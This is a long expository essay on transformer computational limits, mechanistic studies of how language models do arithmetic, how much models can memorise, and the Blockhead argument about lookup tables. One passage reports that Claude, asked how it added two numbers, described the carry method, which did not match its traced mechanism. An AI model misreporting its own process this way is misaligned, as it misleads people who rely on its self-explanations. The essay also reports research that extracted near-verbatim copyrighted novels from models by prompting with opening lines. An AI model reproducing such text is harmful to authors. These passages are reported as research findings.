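One forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, however well the model learns. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) cites a 2023 proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that this limits a single pass to problems in the class TC⁰. These are problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. The gates can take any number of inputs and output the majority value, so the circuits can count.

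Suppose five cups stand in a row and each instruction rearranges them. We can find their final order by repeatedly combining the instructions in pairs, which takes only one more round each time the number of instructions doubles. This problem is among the hardest in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits can solve with a depth that grows this slowly. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as most researchers believe, no fixed number of transformer layers is enough for instruction sequences of every length. Under the same assumption, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) shows that a transformer of fixed depth can't always follow a chain of links to its end.

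These results concern inputs that grow without limit, and they don't show at what length a given model will fail. For any fixed length, a large enough table could store the answer for every input.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes limits that don't need the assumption and are based on how much information attention can bring to a position. For example, a layer with 12 heads that each deliver 64 16-bit numbers can bring in at most 12,288 bits at a time.

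### What written steps add

As with the turnstile, a model can get around the limit on depth by writing out its steps, which lets it use the same stored facts again. Once it has written "Texas", for example, it can look up the capital from the first layer onwards. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* cites a 2021 experiment in which a model with six billion parameters solved 20.6% of school maths problems with written steps but only 5.2% when trained to answer directly.

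How much power the steps add depends on how many there are. According to the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), the steps help only modestly if their number grows with the logarithm of the input length, but if it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can imitate any finite automaton, such as the turnstile. With polynomially many steps, a transformer can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that with no limit on steps, a transformer can imitate any Turing machine.

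Not all of these comparisons have been proved:

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| A single pass of fixed depth stays within TC⁰ | Proved |
| A single pass can't track the five cups at every length | Depends on TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Polynomially many written steps can solve problems that a single pass can't | Depends on some polynomial-time problem lying outside TC⁰ |
| Unlimited written steps can solve problems that a single pass can't | Proved, because some solvable problems need more than polynomial time |
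| The depth needed to compose functions generally grows in proportion to their number | An open conjecture, according to *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) |

Papers from the summer of 2026 still assume without proof that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP in November. This algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP concerns how many additions and multiplications certain formulas require. It leaves both P versus NP and TC⁰ versus NC¹ open.

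Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, mentions that in October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely used assumption that certain logic problems take exponential time. Any limit on transformers that relies on this assumption has lost that support, but none of the statements in the table relies on it.

A proof of what transformers can express with written steps doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to use those steps. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) cites a theorem about transformers that learn a procedure from short examples and must then apply it to longer ones. Under the theorem's definition of learning, and with a finite vocabulary and standard position encoding, such transformers can learn only problems in TC⁰, even with written steps. Bates's weights can run the bracket machine for as many steps as he allows for,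 but training on short strings may produce a model that fails on long ones.

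## How language models add numbers

Addition is a good test case because a table of answers, a set of rules and an algorithm would look different inside a network. If a model that can add any two numbers from 0 to 99 stores the answers, it needs about 10,000 entries, and damaging one should spoil only one sum. If it uses rules, such as "an odd number plus an even number is odd", each part should respond to many sums, and damaging one part should make all of those sums a little less reliable. If it has learned an algorithm like column-by-column addition, the same few parts should be used for every sum, and the method should work for longer numbers.

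### Numbers as angles

The clearest example of an algorithm comes from very small networks that learned modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. On a clock, for example, six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, because 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues described how one-layer transformers can learn to do this. The network represents each number as an angle, like a position on a clock face, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It represents an angle by its cosine and sine, so it needs a formula that combines them:

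$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their cosines are −0.5 and −1 and their sines are −0.87 and 0, so the formula for the cosine of a sum gives 0.5. A similar formula gives a sine of 0.87. The only angle with that cosine and sine is 60°, which is two o'clock. The calculation doesn't need a stored entry for 8 and 6, so it also works for pairs missing from the training data.

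Zhong and colleagues later named this the "Clock" algorithm. They also found small transformers that used a different method, which they called "Pizza", so even a one-layer network can solve the problem in more than one way. These networks were trained only on modular addition, and a language model trained on ordinary text may add quite differently.

### The rules behind 226 − 68

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for the parts of Llama3-8B that do arithmetic. They used patching, which replaces a part's activity with its activity on another problem. For example, they ran the model on "226 − 68 =" but gave one layer the output it had produced for "21 + 17 =". The more this moved the model away from 158, the more that layer mattered.

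A few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the last position. From layer 16 onwards, a simple classifier could read the answer from the vector there, and the researchers concluded that the later feed-forward layers write the answer. When they held all but 200 neurons in each of those layers at their average activity, leaving about 1.5% active as normal, the model still got its answers right.

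In the key-value view, each of these 200 neurons has a pattern that activates it and a set of answers whose scores it raises. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a single operand, such as an even first number, and often pass information to later layers instead of directly raising the score of any answer.

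None of these patterns picks out 158 alone, but a combination can. In the table below, the first rule describes the neuron in layer 24, and the other two are invented for illustration:

| Rule | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result between 130 and 165 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Nikankin and colleagues call such rules heuristics and the collection a "bag of heuristics". They sorted 91% of the important neurons into types such as number ranges, remainders and digit patterns. The test was fairly lenient, since a neuron matched a rule if about 60% of the problems that most activated it fitted that rule, and one neuron could match several rules.

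Removing neurons gives stronger evidence. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems that fitted the type, and by less on other problems. They also removed neurons chosen to match each problem. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they tested. So a model can usually still answer correctly after losing one rule, but not after losing many.

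This is quite unlike a table that stores an answer for each problem. There are about half a million subtractions that use numbers from 0 to 1,000 and don't give a negative result, but 3,200 late-layer neurons were enough to account for most of the model's behaviour on them. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 covers about 26,000 of these problems.

The model's mistakes also don't seem to come from missing entries. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but together those neurons raised the right answer's score slightly less. Nikankin and colleagues place the mechanism "somewhere in the middle" between an algorithm and memorised answers, because the model has memorised rules. They note that people defined the categories of rule, and that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

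The rules aren't tied to one way of writing a problem. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared bare sums, word problems and Python code in three Llama-3 models, and found a core of neurons that all three formats used. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. Activity from a successful run may already contain much of the answer, so the result is better evidence about how the formats share an output than about how the model computes it.

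### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started with the vectors that represent numbers rather than with neurons. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%.

They found that nine quantities describe a number's vector quite well. One is the number itself, and the others are the cosines and sines of four angles:

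$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\quad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

T is the period, the distance after which the angle repeats. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a point because they have the same last digit. On the circle with period 2, even numbers share one point and odd numbers share another. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the arrangement a generalised helix. Researchers call its periodic parts Fourier features, after the mathematical method of building functions from waves.

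To check that GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced that number's vector with a reconstruction of the right number's vector, built from the nine quantities. This raised the right answer's score by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector and 3.09 for a reconstruction from powers of the number.

They propose that GPT-J adds in four steps:

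1. It represents each number as a helix at that number's position.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
4. Layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for possible answers.

This is the Clock algorithm with several clocks running at once. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the angles. They suspect the model uses the trigonometric formula above, but they infer this from the layers' inputs and outputs. The sum's helix had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

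Finding waves in a model's vectors is, on its own, weak evidence of how the model adds. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They then trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, on the same data. A simple classifier could usually tell a number's last digit from the transformer's embedding but did no better than chance with the LSTM's, even though the LSTM had the stronger wave of period 10. Experiments that change the vectors are therefore more informative than finding waves in them.

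### Two paths to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to split 36 + 59 into two easier problems. Lindsey and colleagues traced the calculation with the same substitute features they used for Dallas and Austin. In one path, which estimates the size of the answer, a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. In the other, which finds the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

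The two results together give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The model doesn't have to carry a 1, as long as its estimate is off by less than 5. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which doesn't match what the researchers found.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) had already described a similar division. According to that paper, waves with long periods approximate the size of the answer, and waves with short periods give remainders, such as whether the answer is even or odd. It attributed the approximation mainly to feed-forward layers and the remainders mainly to attention, but later studies found feed-forward neurons that do both.

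Lindsey and colleagues call the feature for 6 and 9 a "lookup table" feature. The name fits because the feature responds to a particular pair of last digits and its answer exists in advance. But it works like a row in a table of one-digit sums, so the same row applies to all 200 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the feature was active just before the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. In a table of astronomical measurements, the same feature helped predict when an observation that started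 at minute 6 would end.

The sum can also be an intermediate result. For "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 contributed to the answer 27, while other features indicated that another step remained. The row is a lookup, but before using it the model has to determine that addition is needed and which numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues don't know how it does that.

### Months, weekdays and plain sums

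*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B computes the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months as points on a circle, where moving halfway round would give the same answer.

The researchers first located the directions in the residual stream that carry the sum, around layer 18, and then patched them from one task to another. When they copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". These transfers produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, they worked about as often as the model normally answers correctly.

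Copying in the opposite direction, from "six months after August" into a plain sum, made the model answer 14 (August is month 8), or sometimes 114. Counting answers that were 100 too high as correct, the prediction was right in more than 60% of cases, and the model never answered with a month. Totals of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, but they produced different numbers after patching. If the model had been moving round a circle of twelve months, 9 and 21 would have been identical at this point.

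Sometimes the model adds correctly but fails to convert the total into a month. Among the month questions it got wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October, patching still revealed the right total 63% of the time.

Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%. The three calendar and clock tasks use fewer neurons, almost all from the same 28: 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours.

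The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, published a plain-language account of the study, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, which describes each group as solving its own small addition problem. For 6 + 8, the group with period 5 adds the remainders 1 and 3 to get 4, and the group with period 10 adds 6 and 8 to get 4, the last digit of 14.

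A simple calculation shows why several periods help. Suppose the total is 14, and each group adds to the score of every possible answer n the cosine of 2π(n − 14)/T, which is 1 if n and 14 have the same remainder and lower otherwise:

| Answer | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 | T = 50 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 15 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 3.06 |
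| 24 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 3.12 |
| 34 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 3.50 |
| 114 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The answer 14 scores clearly higher than its neighbours but the same as 114, because all six periods divide 100. This would explain why patching sometimes produced answers that were 100 too high. Without the group of period 2, the difference between the scores of 14 and 15 would fall from 2.94 to 0.94. Similarly, when Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons with period 2, neighbouring answers became more probable.

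Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". The study covers one model and only questions that involve adding, so "four months before July" might work differently. It also doesn't explain how later layers turn 14 into February. When the researchers set the waves to a new total, they had to make them ten times as strong as normal to change the answer reliably, which suggests that other parts of the model also carry the sum.

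### Carries and longer numbers

Llama-3 models read any number below 1,000 as a single token, so these experiments avoid most of the difficulty of carrying. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B the harder task of adding three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it needs each carry before it writes the digits to the right.

For 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. Together they contribute 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51 to the hundreds column, and the carry is the whole part, 1. Wen and colleagues found that the model's vectors vary smoothly with this amount. They propose that the model estimates the amount with some error and then rounds down, so an amount of 0.99 could easily produce a carry of 1 instead of 0. The model's errors were mostly off by one and were most common near the whole numbers,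 where the carry changes.

In the eight-row table for binary addition, the carry is always exactly 0 or 1. Qwen3-4B's carry is more like Claude's rough estimate of 92, because both are approximate and a later step has to make them exact. When the model wrote a wrong digit, simple classifiers could often still find the right one in the same vector.

A model may also work out the whole answer before it writes the first digit. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, studied Gemma4-12B, which writes numbers one digit at a time. They took two answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, and replaced part of the vector for one with the corresponding part for the other. The model still wrote the shared first digit, but in 77.6% of cases the second digit came from the other answer.

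A method that adds short numbers correctly may not extend to longer ones. The philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that any finite set of past sums fits many different rules. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), named after him, examines a version of Llama-3.2-1B with extra training on arithmetic. The last digits of the two numbers were easy to find in the model's vectors, but the last digit of their sum was almost absent. Even when the representation improved, accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits. By the test at the start of this section, this is evidence against a general algorithm, at least in this small model.

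### Removing what a model has memorised

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) tests whether arithmetic depends on the same weights as memorised text. It splits the weights of some feed-forward layers into components and estimates the curvature of each, which is how sharply the prediction error rises when that component changes, averaged over a large sample of text. Average curvature is high for components that many texts rely on and close to zero for those that matter for only a few, because changing them makes no difference to the rest of the texts.

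They then removed the flattest components from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training data is public. Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised passages word for word. Afterwards it could complete 3.4%. Its predictions of ordinary text also became somewhat worse. The effect on other tasks varied a great deal:

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
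|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Memorised text | 3–16% |

In one school maths problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as before, down to the final sum of 20 + 80 + 160, and then gave 220 instead of 260. Accuracy also fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78% of its original level for the chief executives of companies, but hardly changed for the largest cities of countries.

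So arithmetic in this model depends on specialised weights, as factual recall does. The experiment can't establish that the model had memorised its sums. Low average curvature means that few texts use a component, and a working mechanism for addition would also have low curvature if most texts contained no sums. Merullo and colleagues similarly note that the lost components might be precise structure like the helix instead of memorised patterns.

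### When a rule is also a wave

The bag of heuristics and the Clock algorithm sound like rival theories, but part of the difference comes from the scale at which researchers describe the network. Take a neuron that computes

$$\text{ReLU}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi(n-r)}{5}-0.31\right)$$

where n is the sum. If n leaves the remainder r after division by 5, the cosine is 1 and the neuron's activation is 0.69. For every other remainder, the cosine is at most 0.309, so the neuron is silent. Someone who looks at this neuron alone would call it a rule about remainders, whereas someone who looks at the vector it reads would call it a detector for a wave of period 5. Both are right.

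The translation works in the other direction too. The following sum of waves is exactly 1 when n leaves the remainder r, and exactly 0 otherwise:

$$\frac{1}{5}\left[1+2\cos\frac{2\pi(n-r)}{5}+2\cos\frac{4\pi(n-r)}{5}\right]$$

Real neurons fit both descriptions. In questions about hours, one of the 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to starting times that are multiples of five and to intervals that leave a remainder of 1. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features are part of the mechanism but consider them only a partial view. Kantamneni and Tegmark likewise found that the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons rise and fall with the periods of the helix.

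The two accounts may also describe different stages. In GPT-J, the middle layers build the helix for the sum and the later layers turn it into an answer. Neurons that make every answer in a range, or every answer with a certain last digit, more likely would suit the second stage. This interpretation combines separate studies of different models, and a neuron-by-neuron comparison could prove it wrong.

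They disagree about organisation. The rules in a bag of heuristics have no particular order, and each is somewhat useful by itself. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons with the same period are more closely coordinated. Each adds an arrow to the same circle, whose length depends on the neuron's activation, and the sum of the arrows points to the right remainder. For those neurons, "algorithm" seems the better word, even though the algorithm covers only a limited range of numbers.

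Other findings fit the wave description less well. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 can't rely only on waves whose periods divide 100, because it would also respond to results between 250 and 280. It needs some information about overall size, such as the straight part of the helix. Some of Nikankin's neurons respond when both numbers are the same, which isn't a fact about any one remainder. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix also explained multiplying by 1.5 and dividing by 5 less well than addition. Juan and colleagues found that the most wave-like directions accounted for 23% of the effect of swapping one answer for another in Gemma4-12B, compared with 84% in Llama3.1-8B.

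## What a model of limited size can store

Llama3-8B could easily store a table of the half a million subtractions that Nikankin and colleagues studied, so it took experiments to show that the model doesn't rely on one. We can rule out a complete table of conversations without experiments, by calculating that no model has room for it.

### Counting conversations

Block based his figure of 10^1500 strings on an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block assumed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense, and that an hour-long test contains about 100 sentences.

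We can do a similar calculation with tokens. Suppose each token carries four bits of information, as if the writer were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. An exchange of 1,000 tokens then has 16^1000, or about 10^1204, likely forms. Four bits may be too many, since the lowest prediction error among the models with Engram tables was 1.71, or about 2.5 bits per token, but that would still give about 10^750 forms. Blockhead's tree branches only at the judge's remarks, which roughly halves the exponent.

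A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits. If text carries four bits of information per token, that is enough to list a next token for every likely text of up to ten tokens. Each additional token multiplies the size of the table by 16, and a table for texts of eleven tokens would already be too large for the model.

### How much a parameter can hold

Training doesn't use all of a model's bits for storage. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how many it does use by training small transformers on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Because the tokens followed no pattern, a model could predict them only by storing them. If a trained model gives a sequence probability p, an ideal code based on that model needs −log₂ p bits to encode it.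 The model has stored 704 minus that number of bits.

The total number of bits stored rose as the researchers added sequences, until it reached a ceiling. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 35,700 complete sequences. Across the models, the ceiling was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits stored per parameter.

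A 2024 instalment of *Physics of Language Models*, by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, measured stored facts instead of stored text. They invented people and chose each one's birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and gender at random, for a total of about 48 bits per person. In the main experiments, the models read each fact in many different wordings, so storing particular sentences would have been little help. The models held about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100.

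The ratio stayed close to 2 even in models with no feed-forward layers, so a transformer can store facts elsewhere. Irrelevant training text reduced storage far more. When seven eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk, or about half as much if a special token marked the useful text.

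Estimates from 2026 also vary with what the model has to learn. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that transformers learning random labels stored only about 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the rest of the model stays unchanged. An adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B stored 2.00 bits per parameter, though longer training might have raised this. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter and cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database.

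At 3.6 bits per parameter, DeepSeek's V4-Pro could store about 5.8 × 10^12 bits. Its 33 trillion training tokens contain 14 to 23 times as much, if we assume 2.5 to 4 bits per token. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, the ratio is between 1,300 and 2,100. These ratios are rough because Morris and colleagues measured capacity only in models with up to about 20 million parameters, but both models almost certainly had to discard most of the detail in their training text.

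### Books that models know by heart

A model can still store some texts completely. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers used for training. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%. Even a model that gave each of those 50 tokens a probability of 90% would reproduce the passage only 0.5% of the time.

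By this test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages in Books3, and it could reproduce less than 2% of most of the 200 books. It had memorised far more of some books. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, passages that the model had at least a 1% probability of reproducing covered 91% of the text, and those with at least a 50% probability covered 43%. Given just the first few words of the opening chapter, the model generated nearly the whole book, and the copy scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

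Chance can't explain this. Cooper and colleagues also tested a novel published after the model was trained, and no passage in it reached a probability of even one in 10^15, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

Commercial chatbots can do the same with some books. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues asked four 2025 systems to continue books from their opening lines. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the same Harry Potter novel almost word for word, and Grok 3 70.3%. Most of their experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book.

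*The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters. At about one bit of information per character, it would take up roughly a millionth of Llama 3.1 70B's capacity. A large model can therefore memorize whole novels even though it can store only a small fraction of its training data.

Language models are most like Blockhead when they recite, because the continuation is already stored and the preceding text retrieves it. Longer memorised texts also need more storage. Memorised text is even partly separate from other abilities, since removing most of it in the loss-curvature study left logical reasoning almost intact. Retrieval is less like Blockhead's, because a match can be partial. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50 tokens of context, but nearly 80% with 800 tokens. In Blockhead's list, 50 tokens would be enough to find a stored string.

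### The argument from size

Could any physical machine pass Turing's test by recitation alone? The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, argues that none could:

1. A memorising machine needs at least one bit of storage for every conversation it might have.
2. People speak about 200 words a minute, and each word carries about five bits of information. The number of possible conversations therefore grows about 100,000-fold every second.
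3. Suppose, very generously, that space can hold one bit in every Planck volume, a cube with sides of about 10^−35 metres.
4. A store the size of the universe would then be full after about 37 seconds of conversation.
5. Most of that store would be too far away to supply a reply in time, because signals can't travel faster than light. Allowing for this reduces the limit to about 27 seconds.
6. A test that short isn't a Turing test, so any machine that passes a real one must be doing something other than memorising.

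The result hardly depends on the size of the store. Making the universe ten times as wide would add 0.6 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density of one terabit per cubic centimetre would last for 5.6 seconds. By the same formula, a trillion-parameter model would last for 2.6 seconds. The estimate of five bits per word matters more, but even at one bit per word the limit would be less than two and a half minutes.

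The computer scientist Hector Levesque made a similar argument in 2009 about a person who can't add but has a book of answers. A book that listed every way to choose twenty ten-digit numbers would need 10^200 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A book of ordinary size would have to explain how to work out the answer, and Levesque argued that anyone who learned it would know how to add.

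McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects to Block for a different reason. Suppose cognitive scientists write a program that models a human mind. Another program could then convert it into a table by working out its reply to every possible conversation, without anyone like Jones thinking up the replies. McDermott argues that this table would be an optimised version of the original program, so we should credit it with the same mental states. Someone who accepts psychologism would reject that inference, because the table produces the same replies in a different way, and the dispute is about whether that difference matters.

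### Block's reply and what survives it

Block answers the objection about size by saying that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition. He mentions ways to shrink the machine, such as limiting the vocabulary or combining a few trees with ELIZA's tricks, but admits that they would only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

A behaviourist could change the definition to require that a machine avoid such an explosion. Block answers that this would concede psychologism, because whether a machine was intelligent would then depend partly on how it worked inside.

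This seems right as a defence of the thought experiment. Shieber's earlier paper, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), even grants that Block's machine is conceptually possible. It argues that passing the test can still be overwhelming statistical evidence against memorisation, given weak assumptions about what can physically exist. McDermott quotes two philosophers, Copeland and Proudfoot, who point out that Turing wasn't offering a definition. On their reading, he claimed only that in the actual world, where Block's machine can't exist, machines that do well in the test think.

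A real language model has a limited number of bits, and a table with independent entries needs at least one bit for each entry. If a model gives good answers to many more inputs than it has bits, it must reuse some parameters for many of them. This can show that a particular model isn't the lookup machine Block described, though it doesn't refute his argument.

A random sample of conversations is enough to test whether a model is a lookup table, without checking all 10^1204. A table that covers one in a billion possible inputs will almost certainly fail on a handful chosen at random. Liu and colleagues trained small transformers that passed a test of this kind, with over 99% accuracy on new sequences from a set of about 10^30.

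Ordinary use is weaker evidence, because people often ask the same popular questions, and a table could cover many of them. Success on a small set of possible questions also proves little. There are 81 million problems that multiply two four-digit numbers, and a list of all the products would take about 2 billion bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model could store that list in a thousandth of its parameters, so GPT-5.5's score of 98.5% on such problems doesn't by itself rule out a table.

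Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, conclude that language models are not literally Blockheads. They cite the limit on memorisation that Morris and colleagues measured, along with evidence that models produce text that isn't in their training data. They add that a more sophisticated sceptic can give up the literal claim and say that models only interpolate between memorised examples.

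### Is a compressed table still a table?

A defender of the lookup view could also say that the model stores the table in compressed form. Programmers often compress large tables, and the result is still a table. This is plausible because predicting text and compressing it are equivalent tasks. Claude Shannon described the connection in 1948, and Morris and colleagues cite a recent study by Delétang and colleagues that uses language models as compressors.

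Arithmetic coding uses a model's next-token predictions to compress text. We start with the interval from 0 to 1 and give each possible next token a share as wide as its probability. We keep the share of the token that actually comes next and divide it in the same way for the token after it. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.5 and then gives a full stop 0.25, the final interval has width 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. We need about −log₂ 0.125 = 3 bits to specify a number inside it. Anyone with a copy of the model can compute the same shares and recover the text from that number.

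Better predictions leave wider intervals, so they produce shorter files. We can also turn any compressor into a predictor by giving a higher probability to texts that it compresses into shorter files.

But the compressed file is separate from the model, and restoring the training text requires both. At 2.5 bits per token, the file for V4-Pro's training text would be about 8 × 10^13 bits, roughly three times what the model's parameters would hold at 16 bits each. The model alone is therefore not a compressed copy of all its training text.

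"Compressed" also has several meanings. A zip file restores exactly what was put into it. If Block's programmers zipped their tape, it would still be a table, because it would have the same entries. Llama 3.1 70B comes close to this kind of storage with *Harry Potter*.

The writer Ted Chiang suggested a looser kind of compression in 2023, when he compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG saves space by replacing detail with an approximation. The comparison fits a model that stores roughly what a biography said and fills in a plausible but false date, but it doesn't fit the memorised novels, which keep their detail. A blurred table can also give answers that were never in it, but only ones that fall between its entries, as when a reader interpolates in the sine table.

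Chiang also pointed out that the best way to compress a large file of worked sums would be to write a calculator program. The program would be much shorter than the file, and it would also give the right answer to sums that aren't in the file. The eight-row table for binary addition does the same when we apply it column by column. If we call the result a compressed table of sums, then every pocket calculator is a compressed table too, and the phrase no longer describes how a machine gets its answers.

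Most tables have no such program. There are 2^n possible tables of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter. So fewer than one table in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, and a table can be shortened drastically only if its entries have a lot in common.

Aunt Bubbles's replies have a lot in common, because they all reflect one person's memories, opinions and way of talking. If McDermott's imagined program could generate them, it would be an extremely short description of the tree. Compressing Blockhead enough to fit into a real computer might therefore produce a program like that, and Block's argument about tables wouldn't apply to it. Its small size wouldn't prove it intelligent, since the particle-predicting computer that Block considers arguably unintelligent would also be tiny compared with the tree.

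Limited space may push a model away from storing separate entries. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, predictions of new text began to improve only once the training set was too big for the model to memorise. One explanation they mention is that the model must then share information between passages to save space. With the largest training sets, from which they had removed duplicates, the models completed new passages word for word about as often as passages they had trained on. Those completions must have come from what the passages had in common with other text.

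## Memory retrieval in human thought

People have limited memories too, and they find much of what they need by matching a cue to something stored. A few notes may bring back a whole song. This suggests an argument by parity:

1. Human thinking relies on retrieving memories by their content.
2. Relying on such retrieval doesn't make people lookup tables.
3. So relying on it doesn't make transformers lookup tables either.

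If the premises are true and both cases involve the same kind of retrieval, the conclusion follows, because one exception refutes a general rule. But the conclusion is modest, since a transformer could still be a lookup table for some other reason, such as storing a separate answer to every question.

### Memories that are stored but out of reach

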